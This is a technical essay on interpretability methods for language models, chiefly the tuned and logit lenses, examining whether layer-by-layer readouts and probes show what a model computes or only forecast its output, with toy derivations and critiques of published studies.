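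If the later layer added its update in 90% of cases, the best forecast would favour "cat", with a probability of about 0.80. The middle state and its effect on the logits would be the same as before. A tuned lens can therefore show an answer at a layer before the model has computed it, if that computation usually gives the same result.

Real hidden states complicate the derivation because two contexts seldom produce exactly the same 1,600 numbers. An unrestricted decoder could therefore, in principle, memorise the output for every state, but an affine map can't. Roughly speaking, it averages over contexts whose states differ only in ways it can't use. The uncertainty in a tuned lens readout may therefore come from information that is missing from the state or present in a form the translator can't use.

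The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly concludes that the tuned lens is designed to show what the model is likely to predict, not what it is computing, and that its translators may hide intermediate steps. The derivation explains why, since displaying an intermediate result that the model won't output next would only raise the loss. The Jacobian lens avoids this particular incentive because *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* derives the lens's matrix from a state's average effect on present and future outputs instead of fitting it to the next output.

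### Common words as the default forecast

A hidden state early in the network may contain very little information about the final output. If it contained none, $\bar P_h$ would be the model's average output over all text, which for a well-trained model is close to the overall token frequencies. A translator can produce this output by setting $A_l$ to zero, which discards the state and leaves only the constant $b_l$. The readout is then $\text{Norm}(b_l)\,W_U$, which ranks common words such as "the" highest on every prompt.

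Early tuned lens readouts consist largely of common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* grouped the top token at each layer by its frequency in Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about 33% of the model's final predictions. The paper interprets this as the model making statistical guesses in its early layers and refining them later, and notes that frequent tokens are the best guess when contextual information is missing.

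The paper tested whether the lens itself was responsible. Its first test compared the average probability that the lens gave each token with the average in the model's final output. The two matched closely, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in the early layers. The tuned lens therefore doesn't give common words too much probability overall, but this doesn't show that the model makes a guess. A lens that gave every token its average probability from the model's output, whatever the prompt, would match perfectly too. If that average were 4% for "the" and less for everything else, "the" would be the top token on every prompt.

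For the second test, the researchers cut the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. They conclude that the common words reflect information in the hidden states, not a flaw in the training. The result is evidence against the idea that "the" appears so often only because it dominates the loss. But a translator has no parameters specific to one token, so training on other common words with similar output vectors could still raise the score of "the".

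The paper also argues that a flaw in the loss should affect all layers, whereas common words dominate only the early ones. But any predictor that defaults to common words when it has little information would show the same pattern, because later states contain more information about the output. The evidence therefore fits two explanations. The early layers may promote common words, or they may contain little information about the output, in which case the translator supplies the word frequencies.

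Belrose and colleagues' comparison with randomly shuffled weights in a small Pythia model also shows how much a translator can contribute to readable results. They scored each vector's list of top tokens by how similar the tokens were to one another. For one set of attention vectors, the average score with the logit lens was 0.116, against 0.070 for randomly shuffled weights. With the tuned lens, the real vectors scored 0.167 and the random ones 0.116. The random vectors therefore scored as high with the tuned lens as the real ones did with the logit lens. They warn that without the random baseline, the tuned lens would have seemed a much greater improvement than it was.

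### When a closer match to the output is not an advantage

The tuned lens has little to offer for images. *LatentLens* (2026) studies language models that receive images as a series of visual tokens, and compares methods for turning the hidden states at these tokens into words that describe the image. The researchers followed the tuned lens's original training recipe as closely as they could. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one of four models and did worse in the other three. In one of those three, it helped in the early layers but fell 31 to 44 points behind the logit lens at layers 24 to 31.

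A likely reason is that the model's next-token prediction at a visual token doesn't have to describe the image, so a lens that matches this prediction more closely may describe the image less accurately. The amount of training data may also matter, since these translators were trained on about 1.15 million visual tokens, compared with 65.5 million tokens in the original recipe.

In its experiments with hidden Markov models, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* trained some lenses on the true probabilities and also trained ordinary tuned lenses on the models' outputs. In early to middle layers, the readouts of the ordinary lenses were also closer to the true probabilities than the models' final outputs were, although these lenses were never given the true probabilities. The paper concludes that a nearly optimal prediction is present at those layers and that later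 layers move the output slightly away from it.

The averaging in the forecast could produce the same result. Suppose the true probabilities are 50–50, and the model outputs 60–40 half the time and 40–60 the other half, for reasons that the intermediate state doesn't reveal. The best forecast of the output is then 50–50, which matches the true probabilities exactly even if no layer of the model represents that prediction. The lens result alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but the paper has other evidence for its own interpretation, since linear probes also recover the state of the hidden process best at early to middle layers.

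### Fitting the final state instead of the output

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time in *Jump to Conclusions* (2023). They also learn a matrix to predict the final hidden state from an intermediate one, but they fit it by linear regression, without a constant, to minimise the squared error. For each model, they trained on one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. Fitting this matrix takes much less computation than training the tuned lens.

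In the largest GPT-2, the top token after the linear map matched the model's final top token 28% to 45% of the time in early layers. Up to layer 44 of 48, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher with the map than when reading the state directly. In BERT, the direct reading almost never matched the final prediction in the first ten layers. The researchers also checked by hand whether BERT's top five tokens fitted the sentence, and 85.4% did with the linear map, compared with 52.8% without it.

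The practical aim was to save computation by stopping early when the readout's confidence is high enough. For a 24-layer GPT-2 and a target of 95% agreement with the full model, the linear map saved 3.3 layers on average, compared with 1.4 for the direct reading. Later work reduced the resources these shortcuts need. *One Jump Is All You Need* (2025), for example, uses a single low-rank map for all the layers at which the model may stop.

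Linear regression fits the average final state, while the tuned lens fits the average final distribution. In the example where "cat" is the top final prediction 30% of the time, the average final state is 0.3 × (2, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 2) = (0.6, 1.4). This state gives "cat" a probability of 0.31, compared with 0.35 in the average final distribution. The gap is small here but can be larger when the possible outcomes are further apart. Yom Din and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of their method and the tuned lens, but recommended that others do so.

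## Why recoverable information is not the same as commitment

The ideal tuned lens readout is a forecast of the model's output from a single hidden state. An accurate forecast shows that the state contains evidence about the output. It does not show that the later layers rely on that evidence or that the model has committed to the answer.

### Recoverable by which decoder?

Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. According to the data-processing inequality, no computation $t$ on $X$ can increase it:

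$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

In a transformer, the hidden states at all positions in one layer together determine those in the next, so their mutual information with the model's answer cannot increase with depth. The embeddings of "The Colosseum is in the city of" therefore already contain full information about the answer, because a decoder could run the whole model on them. A single position can gain information through attention, but its mutual information with the answer still includes anything an unlimited decoder could extract.

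Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but this is of no help to someone who can't decrypt it. They therefore specify a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer may use. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve:

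$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

Usable information is how much access to $X$ reduces the lowest loss that a given family of functions can achieve. If the family contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. For a smaller family, computation on $X$ can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does for a human reader. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, points out that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use.

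Suppose a state has two coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the answer is "yes" when the signs match. The state determines the answer, so the mutual information between them is one bit. A linear probe can only weight the coordinates and add them, which is no better than guessing, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer writes the product of the two coordinates into a third, the usable information rises to one bit.

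An answer is thus recoverable only relative to a family of decoders. For the tuned lens, the family consists of all affine maps followed by the final normalisation and $W_U$. Let $Y$ be a token drawn from the model's final distribution $P$, and let $H(P)$ be the entropy of that distribution. The lowest loss a translator can reach at layer $l$ is then

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l} \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P \parallel Q_l)\big] = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|h_l) - \mathbb{E}[H(P)]$$

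The last term is the same at every layer, so if the loss of well-trained translators falls with depth, the information about the output usable by this family rises.

The logit lens applies the same fixed decoder even when a state is unhelpful, so it can do worse than a guess that doesn't use the state. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a constant guess based on token frequencies. In early layers, the logit lens did worse than the constant guess, while a trained linear probe already did better. The paper calls the logit lens's improvement over the guess "used information". This name is misleading for intermediate layers, where the model never applies $W_U$. The score measures what one decoder can recover and doesn't show whether later layers rely on it.

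Two decoders of the same form can recover different amounts of information from the same hidden states. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) took hidden states from step 256 of Pythia-1B's training and decoded them with the model's readout from step 1,000. The next-token loss was 1.50 nats lower than with the readout from step 256, so the states contained information that the model's own readout could not yet decode.

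A probe may also give the right answer where the model gives a wrong one, even if the information needed for the right answer is still in the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give an example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. The correct class $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the logits for classes 0 and 1 are 0 and $Z - 2$. The model always chooses class 0, with a probability of 0.88 when that is correct and 0.73 when it isn't. A probe of the final state can identify the correct class whenever the model is wrong, but so can a decoder that reads the logits, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model lost the information between the final state and the logits.

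### When the decoder learns the task itself

A flexible decoder may learn a task itself instead of finding the answer in the state. Hewitt and Liang measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by training probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech. The control task was to predict a tag that was chosen at random for each word in the vocabulary and stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks the probe's selectivity.

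A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's success is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy.

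Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. The layer where a probe is most accurate is therefore not necessarily the one that best represents the property.

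*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control-task accuracy measures the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared and contradicts the paper's other evidence. If the score came from the probe alone, the paper argues, the probe should do well on the control task with any representations. A high score may instead mean that the representations make individual words easy to identify.

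A control should test for the shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in its main analysis outperformed their controls.

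A probe can also succeed by detecting a correlated property instead of the intended one. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) note that many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for the category may only be identifying the word. They instead predict the hidden state from a set of known features. If leaving out a feature makes the prediction worse, that feature explains something about the state that the others don't, but this still can't show whether the model uses it.

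### Use depends on the later layers

A model uses information in a hidden state if changing that information would change the output. A probe of the state cannot establish this by itself. Two models could have identical states up to layer 20 and different layers afterwards, and a probe at layer 20 would give the same result for both.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing information. They train a linear classifier to predict a property and then remove the direction it relies on. For a single direction $w$, the new state is

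$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

They repeat this until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they run the rest of the model from the altered state and measure how well it predicts words. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions, because any large change to a state can make the predictions worse.

*Amnesic Probing* first tested the effect of removing information from BERT's final hidden states for complete sentences. A probe could predict broad parts of speech with 92.3% accuracy. Removing this information lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so BERT's output layer relied on the part-of-speech information. A probe could also predict where phrases begin, with 85.1% accuracy against 59.3% for always guessing the most common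 label, but removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the effect of removal.

The random control matters most for syntactic dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word. Elazar and colleagues conclude that this information is important because removing it reduced word-prediction accuracy to 7.1%. However, they had to remove 738 of the state's 768 dimensions to do so, and removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy to 12.3%. When they hid the word from BERT, accuracy was 4.67% after either removal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether BERT uses dependency labels.

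The effect of removing a property also depends on the layer. When the word was hidden, removing information about its broad part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a property is easiest to read can therefore differ from the layer where the model most depends on it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that an unchanged output doesn't prove that the model ignores the removed information, because a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. The method also removes only information that a linear classifier can find, and may remove correlated properties too.

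### What counts as commitment

A transformer is committed before its first layer in a trivial sense, because its computation is deterministic and the prompt fixes the output distribution. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about written answers. If a model always picks the most probable token, restarting it halfway through an answer reproduces the rest word for word, so reaching the same conclusion is not evidence that the model was already committed to it at that point.

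A useful definition therefore needs a measured preference that could have changed later but didn't. For a yes-or-no question, Zhang and colleagues compute the log-odds $\delta_t$ of "yes" against "no" after each token $t$ of the model's text. Let $a_t$ be the preferred answer at that point and $a^\star$ the answer the model eventually gives. The commitment time is

$$\tau_{\text{commit}} = \min\{t : a_t = a^\star,\ |\delta_t| \ge \gamma,\ a_s = a^\star \text{ for all later } s\}$$

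where $t$ and $s$ run over the tokens before the answer becomes visible. They set the margin $\gamma$ to 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.88. A model can be committed to a wrong answer by this definition, and an observer can only identify the commitment time afterwards.

Belrose and colleagues use a comparable measure across layers called prediction depth, the number of layers after which a prompt's top prediction stops changing. Zhang and colleagues calculate the preference from the model's own output probabilities, whereas prediction depth relies on a lens at every intermediate layer. Prediction depth therefore measures the stability of the lens readouts, which may differ from the stability of anything the model uses.

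### An accurate forecast from a bit that nothing reads

A small model shows how far the three claims can diverge. It has two-coordinate states and no normalisation, and it outputs "Rome" and "Paris" equally often. At layer $l$ the state is $(b, 0)$, where $b$ is either +1 or −1. A later attention head copies another bit, $c$, from an earlier word into the second coordinate, so the final state is $(b, c)$. The logits are $5c$ for "Rome" and $-5c$ for "Paris", so the output almost certainly matches $c$. Neither the later layers nor the output matrix uses $b$. But $b$ equals $c$ in 90% of texts, perhaps because both reflect the topic.

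At layer $l$, the logit lens gives each city a probability of 0.5 because the output matrix ignores $b$. The Jacobian lens gives the same result because the later layers add $c$ regardless of the existing state, which makes its matrix the identity. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the logit lens as the special case of the Jacobian lens where the matrix is the identity.

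For the tuned lens, $b$ is valuable evidence. The ideal translator writes about $0.22b$ into the second coordinate. When $b$ is +1, this produces logits of 1.1 and −1.1 and a probability of 0.9 for "Rome". The forecast is well calibrated, because 90% of such texts do end in "Rome". Without $b$, the uncertainty about the output is one bit. With $b$, it is

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.47$$

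bits, so $b$ provides 0.53 bits of usable information.

If $b$ flips from +1 to −1 and nothing else changes, the lens's probability for "Rome" drops from 0.9 to 0.1, but the model's output stays the same. The lens has therefore recovered information that the model doesn't use.

The readouts can still look like commitment. In 90% of texts, the lens ranks the eventual answer first at layer $l$ and at every later layer. For these texts, prediction depth would place the decision at layer $l$ or earlier, before the bit that determines the answer has reached this position.

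### Four ways a readout can mislead

A tuned lens may compute an answer that the state doesn't yet contain. Suppose a state represents Italy but not yet Rome. If the vectors for different countries are linearly independent, a single matrix can map each one to the output vector of its capital. The tuned lens could then display "Rome" because its translator has done the lookup that the model would do later. Dai and colleagues avoided the tuned lens partly because its translators can absorb computation from later layers. The logit lens can't store such a lookup because it has no trained parameters of its own. Leaving some countries out of the tuned lens's training text could reveal the problem. A lens that memorised the lookup should fail on those countries, while one that reads a capital already in the state should still work.

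A model can also carry information it doesn't use, like $b$ in the two-bit model. This is mainly a problem for the tuned lens and trained probes. The logit lens is less vulnerable because anything $W_U$ can read remains in the residual stream and affects the output unless a later layer cancels it. Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by changing it and checking whether the output changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that trained models used only one of three decodable variables.

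In other cases, an early preference affects the output even though a later layer reverses it. In the second cat and dog model, the middle state (0, 2) favours "dog", and a later layer adds (2, −2), so "cat" wins with a probability of 0.88. If the middle state were (0, 0), the final state would be (2, −2) and "cat" would have a probability of 0.98. The early preference for "dog" therefore lowered the probability of "cat", but the model never committed to "dog". The logit lens shows this preference correctly, and would mislead only someone who took it for the final prediction. The tuned lens can hide the preference, because it shows "cat" from the start if the later layer usually reverses "dog". Removing the later layer's update would reveal the conflict, since the output would then be "dog".

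A model may use information that never appears as a vocabulary token. At the word "Colosseum", the state may contain the city for later positions to copy, but both lenses read out a prediction of the next word, "is". Other information, such as how many brackets are still open, may not correspond to any single token. To find such information, researchers need a probe for the specific property, followed by patching to test whether the model uses it.

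The numbers behind a readout can contain more than its top tokens show. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images whether a picture contained a certain object. They trained probes on several kinds of data from the models, including full hidden states, final logits, and just the tuned lens scores for the top two answer tokens (in practice "yes" and "no") across the layers. Even from these two tokens' scores, probes could recover much information about features the question hadn't mentioned.

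### How much an early readout is worth

One of the tuned lens's safeguards against spurious answers is that it is trained to match the model's own output. Even in the two-bit model, the lens relies on $b$ only because $b$ predicts the output. But this safeguard has limits, since Fedzechkina and colleagues found that information irrelevant to the answer still reached the readouts.

The translator's affine form is a second safeguard because it limits what the translator can compute. For example, it can't compute whether two numbers have the same sign. If the translator reliably predicts "Rome" on new prompts, the states must contain evidence for "Rome" in a fairly simple form. A large neural network decoder would give much less assurance of this.

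Bits like $b$ may rarely matter in practice. In one layer of Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues found no direction that strongly influenced the tuned lens but not the model. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer needs.

For some purposes, an accurate prediction is enough. A program that stops the computation early to save time only needs to predict what the full model would output, and in the two-bit model the lens predicts this correctly 90% of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly describes probes as suitable for detecting information and suggesting hypotheses, as long as researchers test any causal claim separately.

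The lens's forecast is reliable only while $b$ and $c$ stay correlated. Suppose they agree in just half of a new set of texts. The lens still gives a probability of 0.9 to the city that $b$ indicates, so its average loss rises from 0.47 to 1.74 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit it would get by always answering 50–50. The model's outputs still depend on $c$ as before, so a user could not tell from them that the lens had stopped working.

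## What layer-by-layer readouts of ordinary text show

Many studies apply the two lenses to ordinary text or standard benchmark questions, where nobody knows in advance what a middle layer should contain. These studies can describe how the decoded prediction changes with depth. But a change may come from the model's computation or from the decoder, so any conclusion about the model depends heavily on the controls.

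### Refinement in small steps

Iterative inference is the idea that each layer of a network slightly improves a running prediction. Jastrzębski and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for image classifiers with residual connections, and Belrose and colleagues repeat the argument for transformers. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss that results from applying the model's final classifier directly to a state $h$. If the updates are small, then approximately

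$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

The gradient on the right points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so an update whose dot product with the gradient is negative lowers the loss. Training should favour such updates.

This test produced the earlier finding that at least 95% of the updates in every layer of Pythia 6.9B point slightly away from the gradient. The cosine similarities were at most 0.05 in absolute value. But the vectors have 8,388,608 entries (4,096 for each of 2,048 token positions), and random vectors with that many entries are almost exactly perpendicular. Virtually all the real pairs had a cosine similarity below −0.0006, compared with only 5% of random pairs.

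A cosine of −0.05 means that 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest may store information for later layers or other positions, or change the state in ways that don't affect the final classifier's output. Since $\mathcal{L}$ applies that classifier directly, the result describes roughly what the logit lens measures, which is that applying the output matrix to the state tends to give better predictions from layer to layer.

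Belrose and colleagues measured average loss over about 16 million tokens and found that it tends to fall smoothly from layer to layer, but predictions on a single prompt can still change abruptly. In nostalgebraist's example, the second "plasma" ranked poorly until the last layers of GPT-2.

### Prediction depth

Prediction depth measures when the readout for a single prompt settles. Let $t_l(x)$ be the lens's top token after layer $l$ on prompt $x$, and $t_L(x)$ the model's final top token. Then

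$$\text{depth}(x) = \min\{l : t_m(x) = t_L(x) \text{ for all } m \ge l\}$$

If the top tokens after layers 1 through 6 are "the", "Rome", "Paris", "Rome", "Rome" and "Rome", the prediction depth is 4, even though "Rome" first reached the top at layer 2.

Baldock and colleagues introduced prediction depth for image classifiers in 2021 and found that the classifiers took longer to learn images with a high prediction depth. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the same holds for Pythia 12B, which has 143 evenly spaced public checkpoints from its training. For each question in 11 benchmark tasks, they found the training step after which the model's answer no longer changed, and correlated it with the question's prediction depth in the finished model.

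With the tuned lens, the layer at which a prediction settled correlated positively with how late in training the model learned the example on all 11 tasks. The correlation ranged from 0.16 on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, to 0.66 on PiQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. It was higher than with the logit lens on 8 of the 11. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so a researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that predictions settle in earlier layers for questions the model learned later.

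These results support prediction depth as a rough measure of difficulty, but the training measure, "iteration learned", records when the answer stopped changing, whether or not it was right. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, the finished model scored only 21.4%, below the 25% expected from chance, yet the correlation was still 0.50. A default answer could produce part of this correlation. If a model favours one option from early in training and the lens also shows that option from early layers, questions that end with it will look easy on both measures.

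Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, asked whether wrong answers settle later than right ones. They applied the tuned lens to five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 11 multiple-choice datasets, some in several versions. At each layer they applied the softmax only to the scores of the answer letters, so the letters' probabilities added to one even if other tokens scored far higher.

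On average, the probability of the eventual answer rose abruptly at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, although it ended up lower for wrong answers. The jump must occur at similar depths for many questions, because the average would rise gradually if the jumps were spread across the network. Kim and colleagues interpret the jump as the point where the model selects its answer. But the information may already be in the state at earlier layers and only become readable by an affine map at the jump.

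The correlation between a wrong answer and a later prediction depth was weak but usually positive. Kim and colleagues report that 97% of the correlations were positive and 80% were below 0.3, but of the 85 values in their table, 95% are positive and 68% are below 0.3. The highest is 0.48. Even a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance, so prediction depth would be a poor warning sign for individual errors. Wrong answers are also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, since a model can be confidently wrong or right by luck.

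### From common words to specific ones

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung et al., 2025, revised 2026) is the most detailed study of what the tuned lens shows at each depth. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B paragraphs from English Wikipedia, cut off at random points. Pythia's first-layer readouts mostly show one of the ten most frequent tokens, and later layers replace many of these with rarer words. The researchers call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

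One measure of this replacement is how often a layer's top token differs from the model's final one. In Pythia, when the first layer's top token was among the ten most frequent tokens, it differed from the final prediction about 80% of the time. The rate was close to 100% for tokens outside the hundred most frequent.

An 80% rate of "overturned" predictions at the first layer shows that first-layer readouts predict the final token poorly, but not that the model made a decision and later reversed it. A readout with no information would also have a high rate. If a lens showed "the" at layer 1 on every prompt, its top token would differ from the final one whenever the model predicted anything else. The ten most frequent tokens together make up about a third of Pythia's final predictions, so "the" alone must account for less than that, and this lens's rate would exceed 67%.

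The researchers also recorded the layer at which the model's final prediction first became the top-ranked token, grouped by part of speech. In Pythia and Llama 3, this happened around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. They conclude that models use fewer layers for easier words. But a lens that defaults to common words would produce a similar result, because it would be right from the start whenever the model ends up predicting "the", even without any information about the prompt. To separate the two explanations, one would also have to count how often the early readout shows "the" when the model ends up predicting something else.

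The pattern for factual answers is harder to attribute to common words. When Pythia was asked questions such as where the Statue of Liberty is located, the first token of correct three-token answers like "New York City" became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. This makes sense because "New York" in the text already makes "City" likely.

Single-token answers in Pythia also appeared earlier than the first token of longer answers, at around layer 15 rather than layer 25. The researchers suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of a long answer before starting it. But tokenizers tend to give frequent names a single token, so single-token answers may appear earlier because the model has learned them better. The gap disappeared when the researchers looked at wrong answers.

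One check measured how often the model would give the same token if it stopped at an earlier layer. At layer 10, the readout matched the final prediction almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words. This measurement is useful for saving computation, but it can't independently confirm the tuned lens readouts, because early stopping uses those readouts.

### Is the early readout a guess?

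Gupta and his co-authors argue that the early layers make statistical guesses, and that models naturally learn this strategy under the pressure to predict well in pre-training. But the pre-training loss applies only to the final output, so a first-layer state that decodes to nonsense doesn't increase the loss if later layers can use it. The translator's loss, by contrast, directly favors common words at any layer where the state is uninformative.

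*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which compares several lenses on Anthropic's Claude models, tests where the early forecast comes from. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens and the logit lens associated each vocabulary token with nearly the same direction in the hidden state (average cosine similarity about 0.9), yet their readouts differed greatly. Removing the tuned lens's learned constant $b_l$ reduced this difference to almost zero. The learned matrix was therefore effectively the identity, and the tuned lens's advantage at these layers came from the constant alone.

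Such a lens can't distinguish between prompts any better than the logit lens does. Leaving out normalisation, the difference between its scores for two states $h$ and $h'$ is

$$(h + b_l)W_U - (h' + b_l)W_U = (h - h')W_U$$

The constant raises the scores of common words on every prompt, so it cancels when prompts are compared. Everything specific to a prompt comes from the same direct readout that the logit lens gives, which is mostly noise at this depth. The paper concludes that the tuned lens "is ignoring the input" in these layers. This is a little too strong, because the state still enters the formula, but the improvement over the logit lens does not depend on the input.

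*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports two ablations, one comparing average probabilities and the other reducing the weight of "the" in the lens's loss. Neither shows whether the lens's predictions come from the hidden state or from what the lens learned about text in general, because a learned constant alone could produce both results.

The overturn rates in the same study are consistent with the result from Claude. When Pythia's first-layer readout is not one of the most common words, it is almost always wrong. If these readouts came from reliable information about the prompt, like "Obama" after "Barack", later layers should overturn them less often than default guesses, but they overturn them more often.

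The Claude result may not hold for Pythia or Llama, whose translators could use more of the early state. One could test this directly by training a second lens for these models that learns only a constant, and comparing its accuracy with that of the full tuned lens. If the two were equally accurate at layer 1, the early common words would come from the lens. If the full lens were clearly better, the state would contain some usable information about the next token, but this wouldn't show that later layers use that information as an initial prediction and refine it. Until someone makes this comparison, it is safer to say that early states contain little information about the output that an affine map can read.

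### Collecting the options, then choosing

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports a different sequence for questions with a fixed set of answers. It covers four tasks, including MMLU, a broad knowledge test with options A to D, and SST, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt began with four solved examples. In roughly the first half of the network, all the valid options rose to the top of the tuned lens's ranking. In the second half, they stayed there but changed order.

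On MMLU, Pythia's middle layers tended to favour option A. On SST, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. Such defaults can distort prediction depth as a measure of difficulty, because it would be low for many positive reviews and high for negative ones even if they were equally hard.

To test the two phases without a lens, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on an SST prompt, saved the hidden state at the last position before the answer, and inserted it at the same layer and position in a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one.

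The researchers used the lens to predict where this switch would happen. They defined the transition as the first layer at which the top tokens were exactly the valid options, meaning the top four for MMLU or the top two for SST. This layer agreed well with the switch in the patching experiment for GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but it came too late for Llama 3 8B. In that model, the middle layers ranked "neutral" highly for film reviews, although it wasn't an option, and sometimes had a lower-case letter in place of an MMLU option. The state had already fixed the kind of answer at these layers, but the definition required the exact options.

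Patching provides much better evidence than the ranks alone that the model uses the information the lens displays as a group of options. After a late patch, the state at the last position determines what kind of answer the model gives, but if the patch is early, the remaining layers can still read the MMLU question from other positions and replace what was inserted.

The experiment does not test the second phase, in which the model supposedly chooses between the options it has collected. The researchers counted only whether the output was an SST option or an MMLU option, and a late patch would produce "positive" or "negative" whether the patched state contained both candidates or a finished answer. Patching between two film reviews with opposite answers would be more informative. The output should follow the review in the prompt if the model has only collected the options, and the patched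 state if it has already chosen.

### Do multilingual models think in English?

Researchers have also used readouts to investigate which language a model uses internally. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up 89.7% of the model's training text and Chinese 0.13%. They used the logit lens because a tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output, would have hidden any English word that appeared in the layers before a Chinese output.

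Tokens in ordinary text are often hard to assign to one language. For example, "an" is a word in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore wrote prompts with one obvious next word. One set gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. Others asked the model to repeat a word or to fill a gap in a sentence. For Chinese they used 139 words that were single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and had single-token English translations. This let them read off the probabilities of the Chinese word, such as 花, and its English counterpart, "flower", at each layer. They repeated the experiments with German, French and Russian, leaving out words that begin with the same token as the English version.

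On the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers, where the readout was nearly uniform, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a maximum of 15. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply. The probability of the Chinese word grew slowly, then rose steeply over the last five layers and overtook the English word only near the end. The pattern was similar in all three model sizes. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese and English versions rose together, but when it repeated words in the other languages, the English version still rose first.

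Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2's middle layers work in an abstract "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages, and that the last layers map from this space to words of the required language. This is more cautious than the obvious interpretation, that Llama 2 finds the answer in English and then translates it.

A toy model illustrates how English could appear in the readout without being an intermediate step in the computation. The model has no normalisation, and its states have two coordinates, one for the concept of a flower and one for Chinese as the output language. The output vector of "flower" is (1, 0) and that of 花 is (0.8, 1). At a middle layer the state is (5, 0), so the logits are 5 for "flower" and 4 for 花, and the logit lens gives "flower" a probability of 0.73. A later layer adds (0, 3) because the prompt calls for Chinese. This changes the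 logits to 5 and 7 and gives 花 a probability of 0.88. The top prediction switches from English to Chinese because the model added the output language to the concept, not because it translated an English word.

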